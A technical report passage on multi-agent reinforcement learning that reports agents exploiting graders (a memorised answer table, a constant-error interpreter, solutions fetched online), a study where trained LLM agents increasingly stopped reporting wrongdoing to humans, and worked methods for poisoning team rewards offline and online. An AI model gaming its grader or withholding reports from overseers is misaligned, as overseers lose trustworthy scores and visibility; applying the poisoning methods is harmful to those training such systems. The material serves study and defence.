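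The number of repositories with a fault doesn't indicate how much reward the fault could bring. Answer tables affected only two repositories but produced the most striking score. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They had access to the public test programs and to an existing compiler that the task needed for other purposes. One agent used the existing compiler to build a table of correct outputs. The grader changed the test programs slightly to catch this, but the table still matched all 518 altered versions. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. More thorough changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time.

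The shared advantage rewards the whole team for such an exploit. Suppose 15 attempts score 289 and one scores 1,247. The average is about 349 and the standard deviation about 232, so under ordinary GRPO the exploiting attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest one about −0.26. Training then reinforces everything the agents wrote in the exploiting attempt, including honest work by agents who knew nothing about the table.

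In another environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that reported an error for every input scored 28.74, about 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Chance-corrected scoring, covered in "Designing and testing a team reward", removes the benefit of giving the same answer for every input.

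Agents often found another shortcut when one was blocked. After the developers removed recoverable solutions from a set of software-repair tasks, one audit found that agents had fetched the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

A single agent could have used any of these exploits, and the audit doesn't compare how often teams and single agents used them. It also doesn't resolve the question of grader drift. The developers used GLM-5.2 both to write the examples Avalon-M1 learned from before reinforcement learning and to grade tasks with written marking criteria, which is close to the situation Zhang warns about. The audit lists grader failures in 11 repositories, but these were faults such as timeouts and missing verdicts, not shared misjudgements.

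### Less reporting to humans

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents behaved in three simulated situations that called for human oversight. They did 30 runs at each of ten points from training step 50 to step 200. In the first situation, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would help solve an evaluation task. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report.

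The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. But the agents told a human less often at later steps. In the first scenario, every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% did. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report to the evaluation team fell from 77% to 20% at step 100, then to between 0% and 3% from step 150, reaching zero by step 200.

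In the falsified safety report scenario, the share of engineers who refused to sign and also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to 36–38% around steps 165 to 170. It returned to 68% by step 190 and ended at 53%, which isn't a statistically significant decline from step 50. Reporting therefore had a lasting decline in two of the three scenarios.

For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem. Their reasoning mentioned alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of cyberattack runs up to step 180, though this fell to 70% at step 200. The last few tests of that scenario used a different version of the model for the agents applying the pressure, so they aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, but reporting had almost disappeared before then.

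Zarov and colleagues hypothesize that reporting declined because training never rewarded the agents for telling anyone outside the team. They say their experiments don't isolate the cause.

Training on a shared reward also didn't always make the agents more cooperative. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, where the hunt succeeded only if at least six players chose the stag, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents increasingly justified the safe option by pointing to its guaranteed payoff. In a game where each player could keep money or contribute to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what the players had, fell to 31% and ended at around half. When players could punish those who held back, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Unlike the team reward, these games give each player a separate payoff.

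### Did the shared reward cause it?

None of these comparisons separates the effect of the shared reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a single-agent model in the same environments with the same amount of computation. About 20% of their training attempts used one agent, but the same model learned from both those and the team attempts. Testing it alone after training measures how it works without teammates but can't show what it would have learned without them. They also compared it with Nemotron 3 Super, which is built on the same base, but that model's developers used a different training method.

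The decline in reporting may have other causes. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex or offered other options. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that learning reward hacks in coding environments can lead to sabotage and other misbehaviour elsewhere. Avalon-M1's agents encountered many exploitable rewards before the developers fixed them. The agents consistently refused to take part in harmful acts, which makes a general turn towards misbehaviour less likely but doesn't rule out a narrower effect on reporting.

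The experiments with Dr. MAS are better controlled, since they compare ways of training the same team on the same tasks. However, every version uses a shared reward, so the experiments can't show the effect of removing it. A direct test would train copies of one model in the same environments, with equal computation, either alone, in a team with one shared score, or in a team with individual credit. If reporting fell equally in all three cases, the shared reward would be an unlikely cause. A larger fall in both teams would suggest that working in a group matters, while a larger fall only in the team with a shared score would suggest that the shared reward is responsible.

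## Poisoning recorded rewards to install a chosen joint policy

The reward exploits described so far came from flaws that designers left in their own rewards or simulators. A team can also learn the wrong behaviour from a sound reward if someone edits its recorded values. Offline learners are easy targets because they can't retry an action to check its recorded reward.

Wu and colleagues worked out how to edit such a dataset at the lowest possible attack cost. Their attacker picks a target policy and changes only the recorded rewards, not the states or actions. The edits must make the target action a dominant strategy for every agent in every state. The target policy doesn't have to be an equilibrium under the true rewards.

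Only making the target policy a Nash equilibrium would be a weaker goal, because the agents might reach a different equilibrium, as the robots can in the crate game.

### The attack in a single state

In a task with one state and one step, each record in the dataset contains a joint action and a reward for each agent. The agents estimate the reward for a joint action by averaging the rewards recorded for it. The attacker replaces each recorded reward r with r̃, choosing the new values to minimise the sum of |r − r̃| over all agents and records.

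The new rewards must satisfy two conditions. First, let tᵢ be agent i's target action, aᵢ any other action it could take, and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the other agents. Then for every agent and every choice of aᵢ and a₋ᵢ,

R̃ᵢ(tᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R̃ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι

where R̃ᵢ is the average of agent i's altered rewards for that joint action. The margin ι (iota) is a positive number, which can be very small, by which the target action must beat every alternative. Second, every altered reward must lie between −b and b, the limits that the learners know to be possible.

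This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. When each agent has its own reward, a solution exists whenever ι is at most 2b, because the attacker can set the reward to b for the target action and −b for every other action.

### What it costs to stop the robots lifting

The attack costs below were calculated for this report by applying Wu and colleagues' conditions to the crate game, which isn't in their paper. Suppose the dataset contains each joint action once, the target is "both wait", and the margin is 1.

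If the dataset stores a single team reward, waiting already beats lifting when the partner waits, by 2 to −5. When the partner lifts, however, waiting earns −5 and lifting earns 10, so the attacker has to shift the difference between them by 16. Lowering the reward for a joint lift from 10 to −6 does this for both robots at once:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | −6 | −5 |
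| Robot 1 waits | −5 | 2 |

The attack cost is 16. It would be higher if the attacker raised the −5s instead, because that requires raising one for each robot. If the dataset stores the robots' rewards separately, the attacker has to shift the difference by 16 in each robot's rewards, for a total attack cost of 32.

Lowering the reward for a joint lift only to 1, as in the earlier example of reward poisoning, requires a total change of 9 and makes "both wait" the equilibrium with the higher reward, by 1. That would be enough to fool a learner that compares the four joint actions and picks the one with the highest reward. Robots that learn separately might still end up lifting, which the attack with the larger total change prevents.

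The smallest edit that works also depends on how often each joint action appears. Suppose the dataset has one team reward per record, with 100 joint lifts and 10 records of each other joint action. Lowering every joint lift to −6 would take a total change of 1,600. The attacker could instead leave the joint lifts at 10, raise the reward for either robot lifting alone to 11, and raise the reward for both waiting to 12. The total change is then 10 × 16 + 10 × 16 + 10 × 10 = 420, if a reward of 12 is possible. Changing the average reward of a rare joint action takes fewer edits, and it affects the learned policy as much as changing that of a common one if the learner ignores how many records each average is based on.

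Separate rewards also give the attacker more freedom. Suppose the attacker wants robot 1 to lift while robot 2 waits, which has a true reward of −5. Robot 1's reward must be higher for lifting alone than for both robots waiting, which takes a change of 8. Robot 2's reward must be higher for waiting while robot 1 lifts than for joining the lift, which takes a change of 16. The total change is 24, but it would be 32 if the two robots' copies of the reward had to match.

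### A limit for teams that share one reward

A shared reward also limits how large a margin the attacker can create. This condition isn't in the paper, but it follows from the definition of a dominant strategy. Start with a joint action in which none of the n agents takes its target action, then switch the agents to their target actions one at a time. Each switch raises the shared reward by at least ι, whatever the other agents are doing at that point. After n switches, the reward has risen by at least nι. It can't rise by more than 2b, because it starts no lower than −b and ends no higher than b. The attack is therefore possible only if

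nι ≤ 2b

The condition is also sufficient in a single-state task, because the attacker can set the reward to −b plus ι for every agent that takes its target action. With b = 10 and a margin of ι = 1, this works for up to 20 agents. With separate rewards, the number of agents doesn't matter, because each agent's own reward has to rise only once.

An attacker can avoid the limit by choosing a smaller margin, as long as the agents treat the recorded averages as exact. If the agents allow for an error of ρ in either direction, each switch must raise the average by ι + 2ρ, and the condition becomes n(ι + 2ρ) ≤ 2b. This makes a large team with noisy data harder to control this way, though attacks that change the rewards less and don't create dominant strategies may still work.

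### Why separate attacks can cost more

An attacker could treat each agent as if it were learning alone and use a method designed for single agents. Wu and colleagues show why this can waste effort with a game in which each cell lists agent 1's reward and then agent 2's:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1: second action | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

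The attacker wants both agents to take their first action. Each agent already earns 1 more by doing so, whatever the other does, so if the required margin is 1, the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards.

A single-agent method ignores the other agent's action, so an agent's first action appears to earn 3 or 1 and its second 2 or 0, and it isn't obvious which is better. Suppose the dataset contains the two matching joint actions once each and the two mixed ones nine times each. An agent's first action then averages (3 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.2, while its second averages (9 × 2 + 0)/10 = 1.8. Although the first action is already dominant, the attacker would have to shift the difference between the averages by 1.6 to put it ahead by 1. With ten records of each action, that means changing the recorded rewards by a total of 16 per agent, or 32 for both.

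The saving depends on Wu and colleagues' assumption that each agent sees the joint action but only its own reward. Agents that saw only their own actions would have to rely on the misleading averages. Separate attacks also don't always require larger changes to the rewards. If each joint action appeared equally often, the averages would be 2 and 1, and neither method would need to change any rewards.

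### Learners that allow for uncertainty

Many offline methods assume that the true average reward lies within some distance ρ of the recorded average, where ρ shrinks as the number of records grows. The attacker then has to keep the lowest plausible reward for the target action at least ι above the highest plausible reward for any alternative. In the crate game, a ρ of 0.5 raises the required shift from 16 to 17.

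In longer tasks, an action also affects later rewards, so Wu and colleagues work backwards from the last step, H. At that step, the value of a joint action is just its reward, and the confidence interval gives the lowest and highest plausible values. For each earlier step h, they calculate

lowest Q at h = lowest plausible reward + lowest plausible value from step h + 1 on

and do the same for the highest Q. The later value assumes that every agent takes its target action from the next step onwards. It also covers every plausible set of probabilities for reaching the next state. The attacker requires the target action's lowest Q to exceed every alternative's highest Q by at least ι, for every agent, state, step and combination of the other agents' actions. This is still a linear program, despite the minimums and maximums inside it.

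A solution exists if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for the largest ρ in the dataset. To see where H + 1 comes from, suppose the attacker sets every reward to b for an agent's target action and −b otherwise. At the first step, the target action earns at least b − ρ and an alternative earns at most −b + ρ, a difference of at least 2b − 2ρ. Each of the H − 1 later steps is worth between b − ρ and b, because the learners know that no reward can exceed b. In the worst case, this uncertainty reduces the difference by another (H − 1)ρ, leaving 2b − (H + 1)ρ.

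Wu and colleagues also give the number of records that guarantees this condition. One example has b = 10, a margin of 1, ten steps, 20 states, four joint actions and a 5% chance that some interval is wrong. With their standard formula for ρ, the guarantee requires about 1,300 records of every joint action in every state at every step. Each episode adds one record per step, so the dataset must contain at least 104,000 episodes. The attack may work with fewer, but this formula doesn't guarantee it.

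More data therefore makes this attack easier to guarantee, but the attacker can only edit rewards, not add records, so missing data can make it impossible. If a joint action never appears, a learner may assume almost anything about its reward. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one combination of step, state and joint action is missing, the attack is impossible against some learners. Full coverage is hard to assume for a large team. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state, and a dataset collected from a skilled team may rarely include the bad ones.

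### How the cost grows with the team

At most, the attacker has to change every recorded reward by 2b. The attack cost is zero if the target policy is already dominant by the required margin. Otherwise, it depends on what Wu and colleagues call dominance gaps. For a given combination of the other agents' actions, an agent's dominance gap is the amount by which its target action falls short of its best alternative, including the margin and any allowance for uncertainty. In the crate game with separate rewards, each robot has a gap of 16 when its partner lifts and 0 when its partner waits. The gaps total 32, which equals the attack cost.

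For a one-step task, Wu and colleagues prove that the total change needed in the recorded rewards is at least the sum of the gaps times the smallest number of records for any joint action, and at most that sum times the largest number. The sum includes a small correction for rewards near the limits. A longer task needs at least as much change as poisoning its last step alone. If it is plausible, given the data, that every next state is equally likely whatever the agents do, the change needed is at least the sum of the changes needed to poison each step separately, because the attacker can't rely on later rewards to make an earlier action more attractive.

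The worst datasets contain exactly the opposite of what the attacker wants. Every agent has a reward of −b for its target action and b for anything else. If each agent has A actions, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of records of each joint action in each state at each step, the attack costs at least

N × H × |S| × n × Aⁿ⁻¹ × (2b + 2ρ + ι)

For a one-step task with one state, two actions per agent, N = 100, b = 1, ι = 0.1 and no allowance for uncertainty, this gives 840 for two agents and about 1.08 million for ten.

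The total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows exponentially with the number of agents, but in this example so does the dataset, from 800 recorded rewards to 1.02 million. The average change per reward is 1.05 in both cases. A large team is therefore no better protected than a small one if the attacker can rewrite the whole file with a program. The growth in total change matters more if each edit takes work or risks detection.

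Wu and colleagues present proofs and small worked examples but no experiments, so they don't show whether the attack works on teams trained with deep learning. Their confidence intervals treat each combination of step, state and joint action separately. A neural network generalizes across similar states, so editing one reward could also change its estimates for other states. The attack might then need fewer edits, or it might fail even though the edited data satisfy every condition.

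A defender can also use an attacker's predictability. In the single-agent setting of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker changes the reward function as little as needed to make the target policy uniquely best. "Learning methods that tolerate corrupted rewards" explains how a learner can take this into account.

### Steering a game with promises

A well-meaning outsider can use similar mathematics to steer people or programs towards a better outcome. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or fine the players, but can promise to pay them for particular outcomes. The outsider pays nothing for a promise if the outcome it rewards never happens. The players must trust the promises, and the outsider must be able to see what the players do.

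In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent using a service alone gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one, and sharing halves those values. The outsider wants them to choose different services, so it promises agent 1 an extra 10 if both choose the fast one and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

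The minimum the outsider must pay for a chosen outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone, so an outcome costs nothing exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. In the crate game, promising 8 to any robot that lifts alone makes lifting dominant, since −5 + 8 = 3 is better than 2. Both robots then lift, so neither collects the 8. Promising 16 to any robot that waits while the other lifts would make waiting dominant, and the outsider would again pay nothing. Having exactly one robot lift would cost 22, because the lifting robot could gain 7 by switching and the waiting robot could gain 15.

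When the robots' rewards are separate, Wu and colleagues' attacker has an attack cost of 32 for installing "both wait", because the attack cost counts every edited record, including records of outcomes that the trained robots will avoid. The outsider's promises, by contrast, cost nothing because the outsider pays only for outcomes that happen.

### Redesigning a game while the players learn

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) applies the idea to repeated games. A designer can change the payoffs before each round, but only changes to the payoffs for the outcome the players choose count against the designer. The players use learning methods whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight shrinks towards zero.

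The designer makes the target action dominant for every player while leaving the payoff for the target outcome unchanged. The players learn to choose the target in almost every round, and in those rounds they receive their original payoffs. The total change to the payoffs they receive therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The method works for a benevolent designer or an attacker, and Ma and colleagues tested an example of each.

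In their volunteer's dilemma, three players decide whether to volunteer. Anyone who doesn't volunteer gains 1 if someone else does, and everyone loses 10 if nobody does. The designer wants all three to volunteer. In their prisoner's dilemma, a mafia boss wants two suspects to stay silent. Both would normally confess, because a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent loses only 1 and the silent one loses 5. The boss changes these losses to 2.5 and 1.5, leaving the loss for joint silence at 2. The table shows averages from five simulations:

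| Rounds | All three volunteer | Cost per round | Both suspects stay silent | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.98 | 85% | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 82% | 0.44 | 94% | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 94% | 0.15 | 98% | 0.09 |
| 10 million | 98% | 0.05 | 99% | 0.03 |

The method succeeded in both cases, but the players needed many rounds to settle on the target. These were small games with known payoffs, so the results are weak evidence about teams of neural networks. Attackers who don't know the environment face a harder problem, which is covered in "Changing rewards while a team is learning".

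The crate game's designer could also make lifting dominant by lowering the reward for both waiting from 2 to −6. A robot whose partner waits then does better by lifting (−5) than by waiting (−6). The total change to the rewards is 8 when the dataset stores the team reward once, half as much as in the attack that makes waiting dominant. Lowering the reward also removes the tipping point, so the robots learn to lift even if they rarely lift at the start.

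### Later work on installing equilibria at least cost

Several later papers relax the requirement for dominant strategies. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) make the target policy the only Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, without needing full coverage. In a one-step game of this kind, a pair of fixed actions is the only equilibrium exactly when each player would do worse by switching alone. The attacker therefore only has to control the rewards in the target's row and column, which make up 19 of the 100 cells in a 10 × 10 game.

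That shortcut doesn't work for team rewards. In the crate game, "both lift" and "both wait" each meet that condition, so neither is the only equilibrium. When the robots have separate rewards, though, aiming for a unique equilibrium can reduce how much the attacker has to change. An attacker can make waiting dominant for robot 1 by changing its rewards by a total of 16, and leave robot 2's rewards alone. "Both wait" is then the only equilibrium, with half the total change needed to make waiting dominant for both. The attack also requires robot 2 to learn or predict that robot 1 will wait.

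*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) also allows the target policy to be random, such as choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often. A random policy can't be strictly dominant, but in a one-step game it can be the only equilibrium if both players randomize over the same number of actions and the permitted rewards leave room for the desired average payoff. An attacker might prefer a random target because players could become suspicious if a game suddenly had a fixed solution. This work also covers only two-player games with opposed interests, and it assumes that the players know the modified rewards exactly.

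*Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to pay players to move step by step from one equilibrium to a better one. Each player responds to what the others did in the previous round. Under the paper's cost formula, moving the robots from "both wait" to "both lift" costs 14, because each needs 7 to compensate it for lifting when it expects the other to wait. Credible promises of payment would move them for free, but only if the players reason about payments they haven't yet received. In games with many players, even deciding whether a free path exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

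*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the new rewards to a fixed list of values, such as school grades or win, draw and lose. A value that never occurs in the original game, such as −6 in the crate game, could reveal an attack. When each player has its own reward, two values are enough to make any chosen joint action strictly dominant. The fixed list also lets the paper's algorithm find the exact minimum cost without choosing a margin. In tests on random 6 × 6 games with opposed interests, the target was the only equilibrium every time, and the costs matched those from a slower standard method.

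When n agents share a reward, the attacker needs at least n + 1 different reward values to make the target strictly dominant, because the reward must rise each time another agent switches to its target action. The crate game has exactly three values, −5, 2 and 10. An attacker limited to these would have to set the reward to −5 when both agents lift, 2 when only one lifts and 10 when both wait, for a total change of 37. If the team reward records only success or failure and the dataset has one record per joint action, the attacker can't make the target strictly dominant for two or more agents. With many records of each joint action, the attacker can mix successes and failures to produce averages in between.

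## Changing rewards while a team is learning

An online attacker, unlike one who edits a stored dataset, changes rewards while the agents' behaviour is still shifting, so each change also affects which rewards come up later. The attacker also has to keep altering rewards for as long as training lasts.

Suppose the two robots learn online and the attacker wants both to wait. As in the offline attack, the attacker replaces the reward of 10 for lifting together with −6. At first the robots choose at random and both lift in a quarter of the steps, so the attacker changes the team reward by 4 per step on average. That average falls towards zero as the robots learn to wait. If the attacker instead raised the reward for waiting together from 2 to 12, it would have to change the reward by 10 at nearly every step once the robots had learned to wait. An attack that keeps the total change small therefore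 leaves the reward for the target outcome unchanged and lowers the rewards for the alternatives, as in the game redesign described earlier.

The total change the attacker must make to the rewards also depends on how the robots learn. If each robot keeps lifting 5% of the time to explore, both lift together on one step in 400, on average. The attacker must then keep changing the rewards indefinitely, by an average of 0.04 per step, which adds up to 40,000 over a million steps.

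### Attack cost and attack loss

Liu and Lai define the attack cost as the total change to all agents' rewards, plus 1 for each action the attacker overrides. The attack loss is the number of times an agent chooses an action other than its target. In an efficient attack, both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T.

Suppose the attack loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, T. If the agents depart from the target 1,000 times in the first million steps (0.1% of steps), they will depart 10,000 times in the first 100 million (0.01%). If the loss grew in proportion to T, the agents would keep departing at the same rate.

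### A game that is expensive to poison

Liu and Lai prove that changing rewards alone can't always produce an efficient attack, even for an attacker who knows the whole game. Their proof assumes that the altered average rewards must stay within the original range, here 0 to 1. Without that limit, the attacker could always succeed by giving a large negative reward for any departure from the behavior it wants, but such a reward would be easy to spot.

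Their counterexample is a team game with two agents and two steps. The agents always earn equal rewards, although the attacker may send them different ones. They begin in a start state and then move to one of two others, called "low" and "high" here after what joint defection earns there:

| State | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
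| High | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If both defect in the start state, they move to the low state with probability 0.9 and to the high state with probability 0.1. After any other joint action, these probabilities are reversed. The attacker wants both agents to defect everywhere, which earns each of them

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38

Now suppose one agent cooperates in the start state and defects afterwards. The attacker can cut its first reward from 0.5 to 0, but the agent still expects

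0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

The attacker can't close the gap of 0.44 without changing rewards that the agents receive when they follow the target. The smallest total change comes from lowering the reward for joint defection in the high state from 0.9 to just under 0.35. An agent that departs from the target usually reaches that state, while agents that follow the target reach it in only one episode in ten. At exactly 0.35, following the target and departing from it are both worth 0.325. Once the agents follow the target, the attacker still lowers each agent's reward by 0.55 in a tenth of all episodes. This adds up to 110,000 for both agents over a million episodes, and the rate doesn't fall over time.

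Liu and Lai's proof shows that some fixed amount of tampering per episode is unavoidable, but it doesn't calculate this minimum. The proof covers attackers whose changes depend only on the current step, state and actions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who lowers the high state's reward only after a departure.

The obstacle comes from the second step. In one-step games, Ma and colleagues can steer players to any target outcome, even one with the worst payoff allowed, while the total change to the payoffs grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The designer starts with payoffs that make the target clearly best, then gradually shifts them towards a table in which every outcome pays what the target truly pays. The shift must be slow enough for the players to keep learning. If the players' regret (their total shortfall against the best single action in hindsight) grows with the square root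 of the number of rounds, the weight on the starting payoffs could be t^−0.25 at round t, which is 0.1 at round 10,000 and 0.01 at round 100 million. Shifting the payoffs this way wouldn't help in Liu and Lai's game, because the gap of 0.44 stays the same throughout.

### When changing rewards is enough

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which a reward-only attack works. The attacker leaves the rewards alone when every agent takes its target action. When an agent departs at step h of an episode with H steps, the attacker gives that agent the target's reward minus

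η + (H − h)Δ

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game, and η is a small margin. By departing, an agent can gain at most Δ at each of the remaining H − h steps. The penalty cancels all of that and leaves the agent worse off by at least η. The attack therefore requires the target's reward to be large enough, in every state and at every step, that subtracting the penalty doesn't take it below 0.

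This condition is hard to meet in long tasks. At the first of 50 steps, the penalty is η + 49Δ. With rewards no higher than 1, Δ must be below about 0.02, so every joint action must earn almost the same reward. Liu and Lai acknowledge that the condition may not hold in practice. It is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack can still work when the condition isn't met.

When this condition holds, the agents' own learning limits the attack loss. Each departure adds at least η to an agent's regret, so if η is 0.1, an agent whose regret is 1,000 can depart at most 10,000 times, and two such agents can depart at most 20,000 times in total. The attacker may respond to each departure by changing both agents' rewards by up to 1 each, so the attack cost is at most 40,000.

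Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have since found an exact condition for when an attack on a single learner, in environments with linear structure, can succeed with little total change to the rewards. They keep the target's rewards fixed and calculate the largest margin by which the target can beat every alternative. Such an attack exists only if that margin is positive. The same kind of calculation gives a margin of −0.44 in Liu and Lai's game.

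They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using a neural network to learn an approximately linear description of each. The learned descriptions varied between runs, so the same task could be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust cases and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97–100% of the vulnerable cases, and the attack failed in 88–93% of the robust ones. The test predicts well for these learned descriptions, but the paper warns that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task. The experiments also involved only one learner.

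### Changing actions as well

Altering only actions has limits too. In a one-step game where joint defection earns 0.1 and every other outcome earns more, an attacker who wants the agents to defect can swap their actions, but every swap produces a real outcome worth at least 0.1. The attacker therefore can't make any other joint action look worse than joint defection without also overriding joint defection itself, which means intervening at every step.

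Changing both actions and rewards removes the limit. In Liu and Lai's mixed attack, when an agent chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. The next state then depends on the target action, so the agent's choice can't lead to a better state. In the counterexample, an agent that tries to cooperate in the start state gets a reward of 0 instead of 0.2 and still has a 90% chance of reaching the low state.

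The mixed attack requires no knowledge of the game, provided that the target actions earn positive rewards, but the attacker must control both the agents' actions and their rewards. With this control, the attacker makes the team carry out the target policy from the first episode. Learning matters because the agents eventually choose the policy themselves, and the attacker can then stop intervening.

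An attacker without a target policy can first look for one. In Liu and Lai's black-box attack, the attacker spends an initial period choosing all the agents' actions, giving them a constant reward of 1, and recording which actions serve its goal. It then uses the mixed attack to make the agents learn the best policy it found. If the agents use a method called V-learning and the initial period grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3, the attack cost and the attacker's shortfall grow no faster than that rate. A million episodes would need an initial period on the order of 10,000 episodes.

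Liu and Lai tested the attacks on V-learning agents in the counterexample game. They give the length as 10 million episodes, but their plots cover one million. When the target was to defect everywhere, cost and loss grew in proportion to the number of episodes under the reward-only and action-only attacks, on charts that run to 1.4 million for cost and 1.8 million for loss, but levelled off under the mixed attack. When the target was to cooperate except in the high state, which meets the conditions for both single-method attacks, all three attacks kept cost and loss below 12,000. The two agents make 4 million choices in one million episodes, so they departed from the target in at most 0.3% of them.

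A second experiment used three can-collecting robots, each with its own reward, for 10 million episodes of six steps. The attacker tried either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two's. The attack cost stayed below 9 million, or 0.05 per choice, whether or not the attacker knew the target policy in advance. These games are small enough for the agents to keep a table of every state, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how large neural networks would respond.

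### Flipping the best rewards in StarCraft

Guo and colleagues attacked neural-network teams with a much cruder method. One of their MARLSafe tests flips the sign of the largest k per cent of the team rewards in each training episode. They used k = 10; at k = 100, the team would learn to minimise its true reward. The attacker needs no model of the game or the agents, but must see the whole episode before choosing which rewards to flip.

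They trained teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, which adjusts the agents' policies directly, and tested each team in 32 battles. Without the attack, the teams won 97–100% of their battles. With it, they won none:

| Map and method | Enemies killed, normal → attacked | Own units lost, normal → attacked | Team reward out of 20, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5, QMIX | 4.94 → 0.06 | 0.84 → 4.41 | 19.74 → 5.32 |
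| 5 against 5, MAPPO | 5.00 → 0.00 | 0.84 → 3.72 | 20.00 → 0.00 |
| 11 against 11, QMIX | 11.00 → 0.00 | 2.00 → 2.09 | 20.00 → 0.00 |
| 11 against 11, MAPPO | 11.00 → 0.16 | 2.81 → 11.00 | 20.00 → 5.89 |

Guo and colleagues report that the attacked teams fled the enemy until time ran out. This description fits the QMIX team on the larger map, which lost about two of its eleven units, but not the MAPPO team on the same map, which lost all eleven in every battle.

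They suggest that the agents learned to avoid dying because the attack flipped rewards for hurting the enemy but left penalties for their own losses intact. However, SMAC's default reward has no such penalties. If the experiment used that default, punishing the agents for hurting the enemy would be enough to explain why they fled.

Flipping 10% of the rewards may also do more harm than it sounds. In a 60-step battle, it affects six steps. An untrained team that lands hits on six steps or fewer would receive a penalty for every one of them, so it might never learn to fight. A skilled team that lands hits on 40 steps would still earn reward for most of them. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the attack changes the rewards. Flipping the bonus for a win, worth 4 on the 20-point scale, changes the reward by 8.

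MAPPO performed better than QMIX when Guo and colleagues disturbed the agents' observations, winning 31% and 66% of battles on the two maps, but this robustness didn't protect it against flipped rewards. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers more than 82,620 experiments and 13 types of disturbance, likewise found that robustness to one type doesn't carry over to others. For example, a team that tolerates noise in every agent's actions may fail when one agent's observations are noisy.

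Other recent work on neural-network teams, such as *BLAST* (2025), attacks through one agent, the subject of "How one corrupted agent affects its team".

### A cube worth 100 points

An attacker can also corrupt a team reward by placing an object in the environment. *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) describes such an attack on simulated four-legged robots learning to walk. At each step a robot earns between 0 and 1 for facing its target and moving at the right speed, and 1 more for touching the target. The attacker adds a cube that gives 100 points to every robot, up to ten of them, whenever any robot touches it. The cube then jumps to another of five fixed positions.

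One touch earns at least as much as 100 perfect steps and adds 1,000 points across a team of ten. Nine of those robots receive their 100 points for whatever they were doing at the time. Broadcasting the reward gives the whole team a reason to seek contact with the cube, but it also reinforces a lot of irrelevant movement.

This is a short, late-breaking conference report, and its project page contains no measurements. Choi and colleagues say that the robots abandon walking and rush to the cube, but the results table is empty, pending the original training logs, and the plots are placeholders. The planned comparison covers two learning methods, single robots and teams, and training with and without the cube. The design is plausible, but the effect is so far only a claim. A reward of 100 would also be easy to detect, since rewards normally go no higher than 2.

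### Steering everyone with one number

If all agents learn from one broadcast reward, an attacker can affect the whole team by altering one number. Every agent receives the same altered reward, so comparing their copies wouldn't reveal the change. This suits an attacker who only wants the team to fail, as in the StarCraft test.

Making the team learn a particular joint policy is harder. Liu and Lai's reward-only and mixed attacks both penalise the agent that departs from the target policy and spare the others, which is impossible when all agents receive the same broadcast reward. Suppose the attacker gives the normal reward when every agent follows the target policy and 0 otherwise. An agent then gains nothing from its target action unless all its teammates take theirs too. If ten agents choose at random between two actions, all ten take their target actions once in 1,024 steps on average.

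The attacker can instead lower the shared reward a little for each agent that departs from the target, but the penalties for all the agents must together fit within the range of one reward, as in the offline attack. In a one-step game with five agents, rewards from 0 to 1 and a target that earns 1, the attacker can impose an equal penalty of at most 0.2 for each agent's departure, compared with 1 when the rewards are separate. If each agent's regret reaches 1,000, the limit on departures per agent is then 5,000, compared with 1,000 for separate rewards.

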